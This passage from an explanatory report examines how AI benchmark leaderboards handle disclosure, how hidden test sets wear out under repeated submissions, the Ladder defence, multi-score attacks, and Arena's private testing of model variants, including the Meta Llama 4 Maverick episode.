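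Policies on newer leaderboards vary just as widely. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 leaderboards for AI systems that process or generate text, speech, images and video. Thirteen accept submissions, and seven keep their test data private. Only one, the UGI Leaderboard, does both, as SQuAD does.

MTEB, which tests models that represent the meaning of text as numbers, lets teams submit scores they calculated themselves. TTS Arena, where users vote on computer-generated speech, also accepts unreleased models anonymously by email. Five of the 24 leaderboards belong to Artificial Analysis, which chooses the models itself. This prevents a team from entering under a false name, but Suri and colleagues found no clear guidance on how the firm chooses.

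### How many SWE-bench entries explain their methods?

As of July 2025, teams submitting to SWE-bench provided their results and logs but did not have to disclose how they obtained them. For *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, Martinez and Franch (2025) followed the links in each row, searched Google and read the submitters' LinkedIn pages, then recorded the most detailed description they found. They studied both Verified and Lite, a set of 300 tasks that is cheaper to run.

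| Most detailed description found | Lite (79 entries) | Verified (99 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Research article | 39 | 40 |
| Blog post | 18 | 38 |
| Notes submitted with the results | 10 | 6 |
| GitHub page | 6 | 0 |
| LinkedIn post | 1 | 1 |
| White paper | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |

The counts leave one Lite entry and 11 Verified entries unaccounted for. Nearly all entries had some description, but a blog post announcing a result may not explain how the system works. These figures are not directly comparable with SQuAD's, where three of the first 20 rows link to a paper, because Martinez and Franch searched well beyond the leaderboard and included entries of every rank.

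In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) defend the lack of a disclosure requirement. They argue that it lets start-ups and technology companies show what their products can do without giving away their intellectual property, so more of them take part. The participation figures are consistent with this, since companies had made 74 of the 133 Verified entries by September 2025. A requirement to publish might have kept many of those entries out.

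Most of the companies' entries had closed source code. Small companies opened the code for 45% of their entries and large publicly traded companies for 32%, compared with 97% for single academic institutions. Overall, 82 of the 133 Verified entries had open code. The best of these solved 75.2% of the tasks and the best closed entry solved 76.8%, a difference of eight tasks out of 500. A researcher who considered only open systems would therefore have had a strong one to build on. On Lite, two developers working alone both based their entries on the open-source project Moatless.

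Even when a system's code is open, nobody outside can inspect its model's training data if the model is private to a company. Of the 88 approaches on the two leaderboards, Martinez and Franch found 16 with open code and at least one entry that used only open models. Someone with enough computing power could rerun those in full. Martinez and Franch could not identify the language model behind 18 of the Verified entries.

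SWE-bench's website now marks the runs that its own team performed or checked, and its default view of Verified is the Bash Only table. These changes make the scores more trustworthy and the comparison between models fairer, but they do not show how a company trained its model.

### Documenting the test as well as the entries

Even with a full description of every entry, faults in the test itself could make the scores misleading. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Organisers would report how they reviewed the tasks, which ones they removed, and what they did to prevent leaks. They would also list any requirements that the tests check but the tasks do not mention, such as a particular function name, and give a separate score for any part of the test that is more reliable than the rest.

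Ganhotra's examples include SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation, but did not publish its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, others cannot recalculate the scores using only the sound tasks.

Most of this is compatible with MS MARCO's secrecy, because organisers can explain how they checked their answers without releasing the answers or anyone's runs. Secrecy and disclosure conflict over individual questions. A list of faulty questions helps everyone correct the scores on a public test, but if a hidden test is still accepting entries, details of what the scoring program wrongly accepts or rejects would help teams tune their systems. The organisers could instead rescore all the entries themselves and publish only the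 corrected totals.

Ganhotra wants the same rule to cover tests that companies keep to themselves. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for other companies' models and did not say what the test contained or how anyone had checked it. Keeping the questions out of training data would justify withholding them, but OpenAI could still have said where they came from and who reviewed them.

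## How quickly does a withheld test set wear out when people keep submitting?

How quickly a hidden test set wears out depends on how many scores the organisers give out, how many examples each score covers, and what entrants do with the scores. Someone who tries to exploit a leaderboard can make random guesses look 60% accurate with about 400 submissions. Ordinary developers have done far less harm, and researchers who looked for adaptive overfitting in Kaggle contests and on SQuAD found little of it.

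### How scores give away hidden answers

An entrant can learn a hidden answer on a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions by submitting a list of guesses, changing one answer and submitting again. The accuracy rises by 0.025 percentage points if the new answer is right and falls by the same amount if the old one was.

A submitter can also learn about many questions at once. An exact score on this test has 4,001 possible values, so it can carry up to 12 bits of information, and one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, call repeated scoring on a fixed test set a "slow information leak" and recommend that organisers replace the questions regularly.

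### When entrants choose systems in response to earlier scores

Suppose first that $k$ systems exist before anyone sees a score. Each system's score on $n$ examples differs from its true accuracy by luck. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that one score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. With $k$ systems, the chance that any score is off by that much is at most $k$ times as large:

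$$P(\text{any error} > \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 4,000 questions, the maximum error at 95% confidence ($\delta$ = 5%) is 2.1 percentage points for one system, 3.5 for 400 systems and 4.2 for 40,000. This error grows like $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ for $k$ systems and $n$ questions, so a test set of moderate size can rank many thousands of systems as long as nobody uses the scores to build the next system.

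If people use earlier scores to choose their next submissions, the worst error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ is the number of test examples. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt demonstrated this in *The Ladder* with an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) describes a slightly stronger version.

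The attacker submits 400 lists of random guesses on the 4,000 questions. By luck, some score a little above 50% and others a little below, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The attacker then reverses every answer in each list that scored below 50%, so a list that scored 49.4% would now score 50.6%. The lists now average 50.63%. Finally, the attacker takes a majority vote of the 400 lists on each question.

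On average, about 202.5 of the 400 votes on a question are right, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is right if more than 200 votes are, which happens about 60% of the time, so the combined list scores about 60% on the leaderboard. On new questions it would score 50%, because the votes there are still coin flips.

The reversed lists have an advantage of about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$, and a vote of $k$ lists multiplies a small advantage by about $0.8\sqrt{k}$, so the inflation is about $0.32\sqrt{k/n}$ as long as $k$ is well below $n$. The table compares the vote with the best single list among the same guesses, which is all the attacker would have without combining them.

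| Random submissions | Expected score of the best list | Expected score of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 55.0% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 60.0% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 69.3% |

Blum and Hardt's original version discards lists that score below half instead of reversing them, and would reach about 57% with 400 submissions. Zheng ran the stronger version, which reverses those lists, on a test of 1,000 questions, and 1,000 submissions raised the score from 50% to about 80%, close to the 79% calculated above.

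Rounding the scores gives little protection unless it is very coarse. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack works whenever the rounding error is no larger than $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is much finer than that. A private part of the test set would expose the attack, but only after the contest ended, so the public ranking would be wrong until then.

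### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that gives entrants less to work with. The Ladder keeps one displayed score for each team and handles every submission in the same way:

1. Compute the submission's score on the hidden test set.
2. If it beats the displayed score by more than a fixed margin, display the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, display the old score again.

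With a margin of one point, a team whose first system scores 70.3% sees 70%. Its second system scores 70.8%, and the team sees 70% again, as it would have if that system had scored 55%. Its third system scores 71.6%, and the team sees 72%.

This blocks the random-guess attack because few submissions reveal anything new. Even without a margin, 400 random lists set a new record only about seven times on average. The attacker can't tell which of the other lists scored above half, and a vote of seven lists scores hardly better than a single list.

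The guarantee covers only the best score so far. Let the leaderboard error be the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the displayed score and the true accuracy of the best system submitted up to then. For a suitable margin, the Ladder keeps this error, with high probability, to at most

$$O\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right).$$

The proof works by counting the histories an entrant could see. With a margin of $\eta$, the displayed score can rise only about $1/\eta$ times, so a short list of dates and new scores describes everything the entrant has learned. There are few enough possible lists that the formula for systems fixed in advance can be applied to all the systems they could lead to. A smaller margin makes the displayed score more precise but lets it rise more often, and balancing the two effects produces the cube root.

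The guaranteed error now depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm. But halving that error takes about eight times as many examples, compared with four times for systems fixed in advance. The guarantee is also weak for tests of ordinary size. Even if the constant hidden in the $O$ were 1, the bound for 400 submissions on 4,000 questions would be about 15 percentage points. No method can guarantee an error of lower order than $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$, but that limit is smaller than the current bound, so there may be room for improvement.

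The Ladder did better in practice than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin from the standard error of the difference between the new system and the previous best. Under the random-guess attack, adapted to the Ladder, this version's error stayed within what chance alone would produce.

Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams in the Kaggle photo-quality contest. Only a few top-ten rankings changed: the sixth and eighth entries swapped places on the private list, and the fifth, sixth and seventh changed order on the public list. Most of these entries were too close to separate. When they compared the public leader with the other nine on the private data, only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from it after a correction for multiple comparisons.

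This test shows that the Ladder would have done little harm to a normal contest. Scores in that contest were slightly worse on the public part than on the private part, which indicates hardly any overfitting, so the test can't show that the Ladder would have prevented it.

### Extra accounts and very small tests

The Ladder limits what an entrant can learn through each account, so an entrant can weaken it by opening more accounts. Zheng extended the guarantee to an entrant with $M$ accounts and found that the error bound grows like $(M\log k/n)^{1/3}$, so thirty accounts would roughly triple the bound. An entrant who used a new account for every submission would see every score, as on an ordinary leaderboard.

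Hiding the scores and showing only exact ranks does not solve this. In another of Zheng's attacks, one account submits a list of guesses and a second account submits the same list with one answer changed. The account that ranks higher has the right answer to that question. By repeating this for each question, the attacker can reach 100% without seeing a score.

The best-known breach of a submission limit involved extra accounts. In June 2015 the organisers of the ImageNet challenge announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in less than six months. The limit was two submissions a week, or about 48 in that period. The organisers warned that Baidu's results might not be comparable with other teams' and asked the team not to submit again for 12 months. They explained that a team with so many scores could pick the luckiest of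 several similar systems and could use the test data to decide which methods to develop further.

Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%, against Google's 4.82%. ImageNet's test set has 100,000 images, so the standard error is about 0.07 points. Among 200 equally good systems with independent chance errors, the best would have an error rate about 0.18 points below their average, which is three-quarters of Baidu's lead. Baidu's systems were probably similar enough to share most of their chance errors, so picking the best one probably gained less than that. But the team could also have gained by using earlier scores to choose its methods, and nobody can calculate that gain from the published results. The MS MARCO organisers apply their submission limit to teams instead of accounts to reduce gains from repeated submissions.

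The size of the test set also matters. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) attacked the Ladder on simulated data with 120 cases, about 40 of which were used for the public leaderboard. The data had 1,000 possible predictors, none related to the outcome. The attacker submitted a model for each predictor in turn and noted which one last raised the displayed score, then kept that predictor and repeated the process with two-predictor models, then three-predictor models.

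After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the model's error on the leaderboard was about 0.4. On new data, its error would have been about 1, roughly the same as always guessing the average. Chaibub Neto and colleagues proposed displaying the average score over random resamples of the test data, which makes it harder to tell which predictor caused a small gain. But too much randomness would make the score useless to honest entrants.

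### What happened in 120 Kaggle contests

These attacks show what is possible, but an organiser also needs to know what usually happens. In 2019 Roelofs and colleagues studied 120 classification contests on Kaggle, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They used private scores to estimate true performance. If entrants had been tuning to the public part of the test set, public scores would have kept rising late in a contest while private scores levelled off.

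They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In all but one, the two scores rose together and stayed close. The exception was a contest to recognise surfaces from a robot's sensor data, whose organisers confirmed that they had not split the data purely at random.

One speech-recognition contest received 24,263 submissions and had only 3,171 public test examples. In the worst case, a lone attacker making that many random submissions to a yes-or-no test of the same size could have raised the score of coin-flip guesses to almost 99%. But the best tenth of the real submissions scored slightly higher on the private part of the test set than on the public part.

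Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, who have usually adapted most to the public scores. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the top tenth scored only about one percentage point lower on the private part than on the public part. Two other contests had larger gaps among the leaders. One had just 90 public test examples. The other had about 4,000 test examples, but they all came from seven people, so the test set was effectively much smaller.

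Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how large the gaps would be by chance alone. In most of the biggest contests, large gaps were more common than chance predicted. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as one would expect from mild overfitting. But the calculation treated submissions as independent, when many entrants use the same software and their scores therefore vary together by chance. And in a contest with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The evidence is therefore compatible with some adaptive overfitting, usually of less than one point.

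### New questions for old SQuAD systems

Most Kaggle contests last only a few months, but SQuAD had been open for almost four years when Miller, Krauth and colleagues tested whether repeated submissions had worn out its test set (*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, 2020). They wrote a new test set and used it to evaluate more than 100 of the systems that teams had uploaded to CodaLab.

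Miller and colleagues copied the original procedure as closely as they could. They drew 48 new articles from the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, using the text from around June 2016. Crowdworkers wrote 7,938 questions with the same instructions and pay, adjusted for inflation.

A drop on the new questions could still have several causes. If $L_S$ is a system's error on the old test set and $L_{S'}$ its error on the new one, the difference is

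$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

Here $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the errors the system would have on unlimited supplies of old-style and new-style questions. The first bracket measures overfitting to the old test set, the second measures any difference in difficulty between the two kinds of question, and the third measures chance variation in the new sample. That variation is about 0.6 F1 in either direction.

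| | F1 on the old questions | F1 on the new questions |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (AllenNLP version) | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| Jenga | 82.8 | 80.1 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 |
| BERT-large baseline | 92.7 | 90.8 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 |
| The researchers themselves | 95.1 | 92.4 |

Scores on the old and new test sets differed by 1.5 F1 on average, and by no more than 2.7 for 95% of systems. For each extra point on the old test set, systems gained about 0.92 on the new one. This relationship stayed close to a straight line, whereas the gains on the new set would have shrunk towards the top of the table if the later systems had owed their lead to tuning to the old one.

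The human scores suggest that the new questions were probably a little harder. Miller and colleagues answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves (for the old questions, they used the development set) and lost about as much as XLNet did, although they had not adapted to SQuAD's test set. The slope below 1 means that the strongest systems lost somewhat more than the weakest, which might still suggest a little overfitting, but the human scores are evidence against that explanation.

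The development set also remained reliable despite heavy use. Scores on it closely matched the test scores for all but three systems, which their developers had trained directly on the development questions. Choosing between versions by their scores distorted the results far less than training on the answers, which is a form of contamination.

A change of subject matter also lowered scores more than years of reusing the test set did. Systems lost an average of 3.8 F1 points on questions about New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. When the researchers answered the questions themselves, their scores fell by no more than 3.0 points on any of these.

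### Small gains that disappeared

Studies of whole leaderboards can miss overfitting in the final decimals, which may decide the order of the leading entries. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (Kooklan, 2026) examines in detail one entrant's choices in a contest to measure muscle thickness, fibre angle and fibre length from ultrasound images. The public score used 103 images and the private score used 206, with lower scores being better.

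Kooklan finished 69th out of 690 teams. Late in the contest, Kooklan made a series of small corrections that improved the public score by 0.00921, from 0.24843 to 0.23922. The same corrections made the score on the private images worse by 0.00025.

Kooklan then compared the public and private effects of 65 individual changes. Only nine of 20 late corrections moved both scores in the same direction, about what chance would produce. Changes with larger public effects were more reliable. Of the 29 that moved the public score by at least 0.01, 23 moved the private score in the same direction, compared with 12 of the 21 that moved the public score by less than 0.003.

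A large test set did not give complete protection, though. Kooklan rejected newer versions of one model because they worsened the public score by 0.014 and 0.009. On the private images, the angle measurements from those versions would have improved the score by 0.012 and 0.005.

This record covers one person's entry, and the changes depended on each other, so the exact proportions may not apply elsewhere. But it fits the Kaggle study well. The late corrections hardly changed the true quality of the entry, so the harm was small in absolute terms. The public leaderboard had stopped being useful for choosing between changes of that size, and the extra 0.00921 did not reflect real improvement. An entrant who keeps submitting at this stage will usually see the public score improve whether or not the entry does.

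### Why the damage is usually smaller than the worst case

The $\sqrt{k/n}$ formula describes what an entrant could do with $k$ scores, and the random-guess attack is designed to extract as much as possible from each. Developers rarely do this; they usually start with systems that already work and try changes they have some reason to think will help. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that in these contests, making real progress was easier than overfitting substantially.

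Blum and Hardt suggest that careful developers also imitate the Ladder without meaning to. A team that changes course only when a new version clearly beats its previous best ignores most of the small differences that an attacker would collect. Its decisions then depend on only a few facts about the test set, no matter how many scores it has seen.

Another reason is that competing systems resemble each other. If two systems are each 90% accurate on 4,000 questions and their mistakes are independent, exactly one of them is right on 18% of the questions, and the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.67 percentage points. If they share most of their mistakes, so that exactly one is right on only 4% of the questions, the standard error is 0.32 points. A team that picks the best of hundreds of similar versions therefore gains less from chance than it would if their mistakes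 were independent.

How much an attacker can learn also depends on the type of question. A random answer to a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so random lists get different scores, and the attacker can learn from the differences. A random stretch of text is almost never the right answer to a SQuAD question, so random submissions would score close to zero and the attacker would learn almost nothing from them.

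A withheld test set wears out more slowly when submissions are limited and when they come from many teams. The speech contest received 24,263 entries, but no single team had all of those scores to combine. Having many teams helps less when they publish their code and copy whatever raises other teams' scores.

### Leaderboards with more than one ranking

Most of this evidence comes from tests with a single main score. Newer leaderboards for language models often publish separate scores for skills such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, which readers can weigh as they like. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this can remove the protection Blum and Hardt described.

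When a leaderboard has one ranking, the best score can rise by a clear margin only a limited number of times, but when it has several criteria, a system can be the best under a new weighting of them without being the best overall. Suppose three systems have error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10% on two tasks. If both tasks count equally, the second system beats the first by ten points. If only the second task counts, the third system beats both. Each system is the best under some weighting of the tasks, so even a leaderboard that reports only clear improvements has to give feedback on all three.

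The number of systems that can take the lead in this way grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Allouah and Duchi calculated how large a test set must be to keep the best score accurate to a fixed precision for every possible weighting. With $k$ submissions, the required size grows like $\log k$ if the number of criteria is fixed, but like $\sqrt{k}$ once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of $\log k$. Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 submissions, $\log k$ increases by half, while $\sqrt{k}$ increases tenfold. The required size stays large even if the leaderboard shows only which system is approximately the best.

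They also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router that sent every question to one of two existing models by a random rule. In one condition, the attacker saw a router's score only when it set a new record for overall average. In the other, the attacker saw a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The attacker then combined the successful routers by majority vote, much as in the random-guess attack.

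Allouah and Duchi counted how often the final router came first on the reused questions but not on a separate held-out set. They ran the attack 250 times on each benchmark, with 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for the others.

| Benchmark | False winners, overall score only | False winners, scores by task |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
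| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

The final router never came first on the held-out questions. Releasing scores only after a clear improvement made false winners less common. On HELM Capabilities, requiring a margin of half a point cut their rate to 66.8% when scores were released by task and to 8.4% when only the overall score was released. Larger margins would also hide some real improvements.

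These results are a reason to be cautious about applying the Kaggle and SQuAD findings to leaderboards with many categories, but they do not show that such leaderboards have already worn out. The attacker made thousands of deliberately random submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. To find out, researchers would have to test the same models on fresh questions, as Miller and colleagues did for SQuAD, but in every category.

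### Ten thousand scores on 100 tasks

ARC Prize's puzzle contest had unusually many scores for its number of questions. According to Cioppa and colleagues, its organisers acknowledged that by 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and that this created a real risk of overfitting. Even if entrants had fixed all 10,000 systems in advance, the formula for that case would allow an error of 25 points.

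The true damage was probably much smaller. An answer in this contest is a grid of coloured cells, so random guesses would almost always fail and reveal nothing. But a team could still use the scores to choose between working versions of its system, and on 100 tasks, one lucky success raises a version's score by a percentage point.

The organisers of the 2025 contest used the 120 semi-private tasks for the running scores and kept the fully private ones for the final scores. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the contest attracted 15,154 entries, or about 126 for every semi-private task.

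ARC Prize also releases a new version of the test roughly once a year and checks for wear by comparing systems' scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Systems usually do better on the public tasks, so a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have been exposed or that developers have overfitted to them. But the gap would also shrink if systems could solve nearly all the tasks in both sets, so organisers would need fresh tasks to tell these explanations apart.

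## How much can private testing of many variants raise a published score?

Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes, lets companies test unreleased models under code names and sends them the results privately. A company can test 27 private variants of a model and release only the one with the best score. If all 27 were equally good, luck would make that score about 13 to 22 points too high, which can be enough to pass several rivals. If the variants differ in quality, the gain may be 50 points or more, but most of it is real because the company has found a variant that Arena's users prefer.

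On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, users write the questions and judge the answers, so there is no hidden answer key. Instead, the scores of the variants that lost are hidden.

### How votes become ratings

A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena converts the results of these battles into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank sports players. It gives each model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$, and the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

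$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}}.$$

Arena finds the model strengths that best fit the recorded votes, multiplies them by about 174 and adds 1,000. On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its battles against the weaker model. With a 50-point lead it should win 57%, and with a 10-point lead 51%. The method accounts for each opponent's strength, so it can compare two models that have never been paired in a battle.

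Ratings are uncertain because they depend on which users happened to vote and what they asked. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, calculate that a rating based on $n$ votes in evenly matched battles has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 6.3 points with 3,000 votes.

### Luck and real differences between variants

If a company submits several identical copies of one model, their ratings will differ by chance, and the highest will probably be above the model's true level. This is called the winner's curse. The same effect makes a team's expected best development score rise as it runs more trials. The table shows how far the best rating would exceed the true level on average if the errors were independent and normally distributed.

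| Identical variants | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

Singh and colleagues give a gain of 17.7 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, because they use a simpler formula that somewhat overestimates the gain when there are few variants.

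Fresh votes reduce the error because the luck that made one copy the winner does not carry over to new battles. If Arena collects another 3,000 votes on the winner and pools them with the original 3,000, the expected error halves.

In practice, a company's variants differ in quality. Let their true ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma_t$, let the errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$, and let $c_N$ be the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The best measured rating is then above the variants' average by

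$$c_N\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

On average, the share of this gain that comes from luck is $\sigma_e^2/(\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2)$. With 50 variants, 3,000 votes each and a true spread of 20 points, the best rating would be about 47 points above the average. About 4 of those points would be luck, which fresh votes would remove, and the other 43 would be a real difference in quality.

The 4 points matter to someone who wants to know how much users like the released model. The 43 points also matter when judging which company builds better models, because a rival that submitted only one model could not choose among 50.

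### Finding Meta's private variants

Singh and colleagues published the first version of their study in April 2025. They combined several sources covering about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Most of the analysis covers January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, or at its research arm. They disclose this and say the study began after they noticed, in late 2024, that one of Cohere's models was appearing in few battles. When they asked Arena why, they learned that some companies were testing many variants privately.

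Arena removes private battles from the data it releases, so the researchers had to find the variants on the site. From January to March 2025, their program took part in 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked the models for their names. Arena discards votes in battles where a model reveals its identity, so this should not have affected the ratings.

The program found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard. OpenAI and Nvidia had two each, and four other companies had one each. Another 16 Meta variants were on the leaderboard for models that read images. The researchers found none from academic groups.

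These counts are approximate. A model's answer about who made it can be wrong, and some answers from Arena's own test systems identified them as ChatGPT. Seven of the 27 Meta variants, "unicorn-engine" 1 to 7, gave only one to four identifying answers each, while others gave dozens. The program could not identify another 14 models, so the true totals may be higher. The three months also came just before Meta released its Llama 4 models, when the company had unusually many versions to test.

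Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice was older. On 14 November 2024 a Google model took first place, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and Google regained the lead with another model on the 21st. They argue that a company could hardly develop two leading models in a week unless it was testing several at once. That is plausible, but the dates do not show how many variants either company tried.

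### The simulated gain

Singh and colleagues simulated choosing the best variant from a family of models with an average rating of 1,200. In the revised version of 12 May 2025, the best of 20 variants scores about 50 points above that average. One summary box there still gives 100 points for 10 variants, a figure left over from the first version. The main text and the appendix both support the lower figure.

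The 50-point gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ. For the best of 20 to score 50 points above average, the measured ratings need a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had received 3,000 votes, luck would account for only about 3 of the 50 points.

The simulation still shows how private testing can reverse two companies' ranks. Suppose one company's variants average 1,200 and another's average 1,220. If the first company publishes the best of 20 and the second submits a single typical model, the first will probably rank higher, at about 1,250. Its published model may really be better than the second company's, but the second company might have had an even better variant that it never tested.

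### Two live tests

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model that reads images, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models scored between them. Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, so a 17-point difference by chance is unsurprising. A company could still have published the higher score and kept the lower one private.

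They then submitted two variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. If the published margins are 95% intervals, equally good models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so Arena's users probably preferred the higher-scoring variant. A company learns most from private votes when, as here, its own tests haven't made the choice obvious.

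The experiment included only two pairs, so it cannot show how much Meta gained from testing 27 variants. The researchers did not have those variants' ratings, so they could not tell whether Meta released the highest-rated one.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. Some users were puzzled because they found it worse than models ranked below it. The version on Arena turned out to be "optimized for conversationality" and different from the one Meta had released to the public.

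This problem was different from the winner's curse. With unlimited votes, Arena's rating would have been accurate, but for a model that the public could not use. Private testing may have made it more tempting to submit a special version, since Meta had seen how users responded to many variants, but a company could also submit one without testing any others.

The later conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes, without naming Meta, a provider that tested 27 private variants before "making one model public at the second position". The model's conversational tuning may have contributed more to that ranking than the private testing did, but nobody has published the data needed to separate the two effects.

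### Arena's reply

Arena accepted some of the study's recommendations but disputed six of its claims. It objected that the original simulation of the gain drew random numbers with an arbitrary spread and did not use Arena's rating method. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, makes the same criticism and reports that 50 identical submissions produced negligible differences. Arena estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would raise a score by about 11 points, and that this gain would fall to zero as new votes arrived.

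The revised study simulates battles and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them, which answers part of this objection. For identical variants, the two estimates are now close, at 11 points from Arena and 17.7 in the study's appendix. The 50-point figure is for variants that differ in quality. Arena argues that it is good to help companies find their best model, and The Decoder quotes it making a similar point about models that learn to suit "millions of people's preferences". This is a fair defence if Arena measures what users want, but the Maverick episode suggests that a model can win votes without being as useful as its rank implies.

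Arena also complained that the study had left out the margins of error for the two identical copies, which overlap. The revised version includes them. Arena was right that the copies' scores are statistically indistinguishable. Arena's ranking also takes the margins of error into account, as Singh and colleagues note, so a small lead that comes from luck may not earn a model a higher rank.

The charge of favouritism is harder to settle. Arena replied that any company may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that large companies submit more because they build more models. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested privately before that period and did so to measure the effect of private testing. Equal permission may also be of little use to a university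 group that does not know private testing is available.

Arena denied that the policy was secret, since it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. But it also promised to state explicitly in future that companies could test several variants at once, and a copy of LMArena's superseded *Chatbot Arena Policy* with additions from mid-2025 includes that statement. Arena apparently had not previously made clear that companies could run many tests and publish one result.

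Arena also objected to the claim that open models accounted for only 8.8% of the leaderboard's data, and gave a figure of 40.9%. The figures differed because the lower one counted only models with fully open licences, not open-weight models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose licences carry restrictions. The revised study gives 8.9% for fully open models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

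### Votes as training data

The remaining dispute was over the data that companies gain from private testing. A company that runs its Arena models on its own servers sees every request users send to them, so each private variant gives it more examples of what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. They also found that 7.3% of one month's requests reappeared word for word the next month.

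"The Leaderboard Illusion" measured the value of Arena data by training three versions of a small Cohere model and comparing each with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests taken from Arena. The version with no Arena data in its final training won 23.5% of the comparisons. The version with 30% Arena data in its training mixture won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112% over the first. The Arena data did not raise scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, where the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

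Arena pointed out that a language model, not users, judged these comparisons, so the result does not directly measure the effect on Arena ratings. Singh and colleagues respond that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings. That correlation comes from comparing many different models, and it may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena's requests. The experiment is good evidence that the data helps on similar requests, but it cannot show how many Arena points a model would gain.

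### The rules since April 2026

Arena's policy, updated on 30 April 2026, still lets companies test several variants of an unreleased model anonymously (Arena, 2026). Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant unless the company withdraws it first. Arena then sends the company the results privately and removes the variant from the site.

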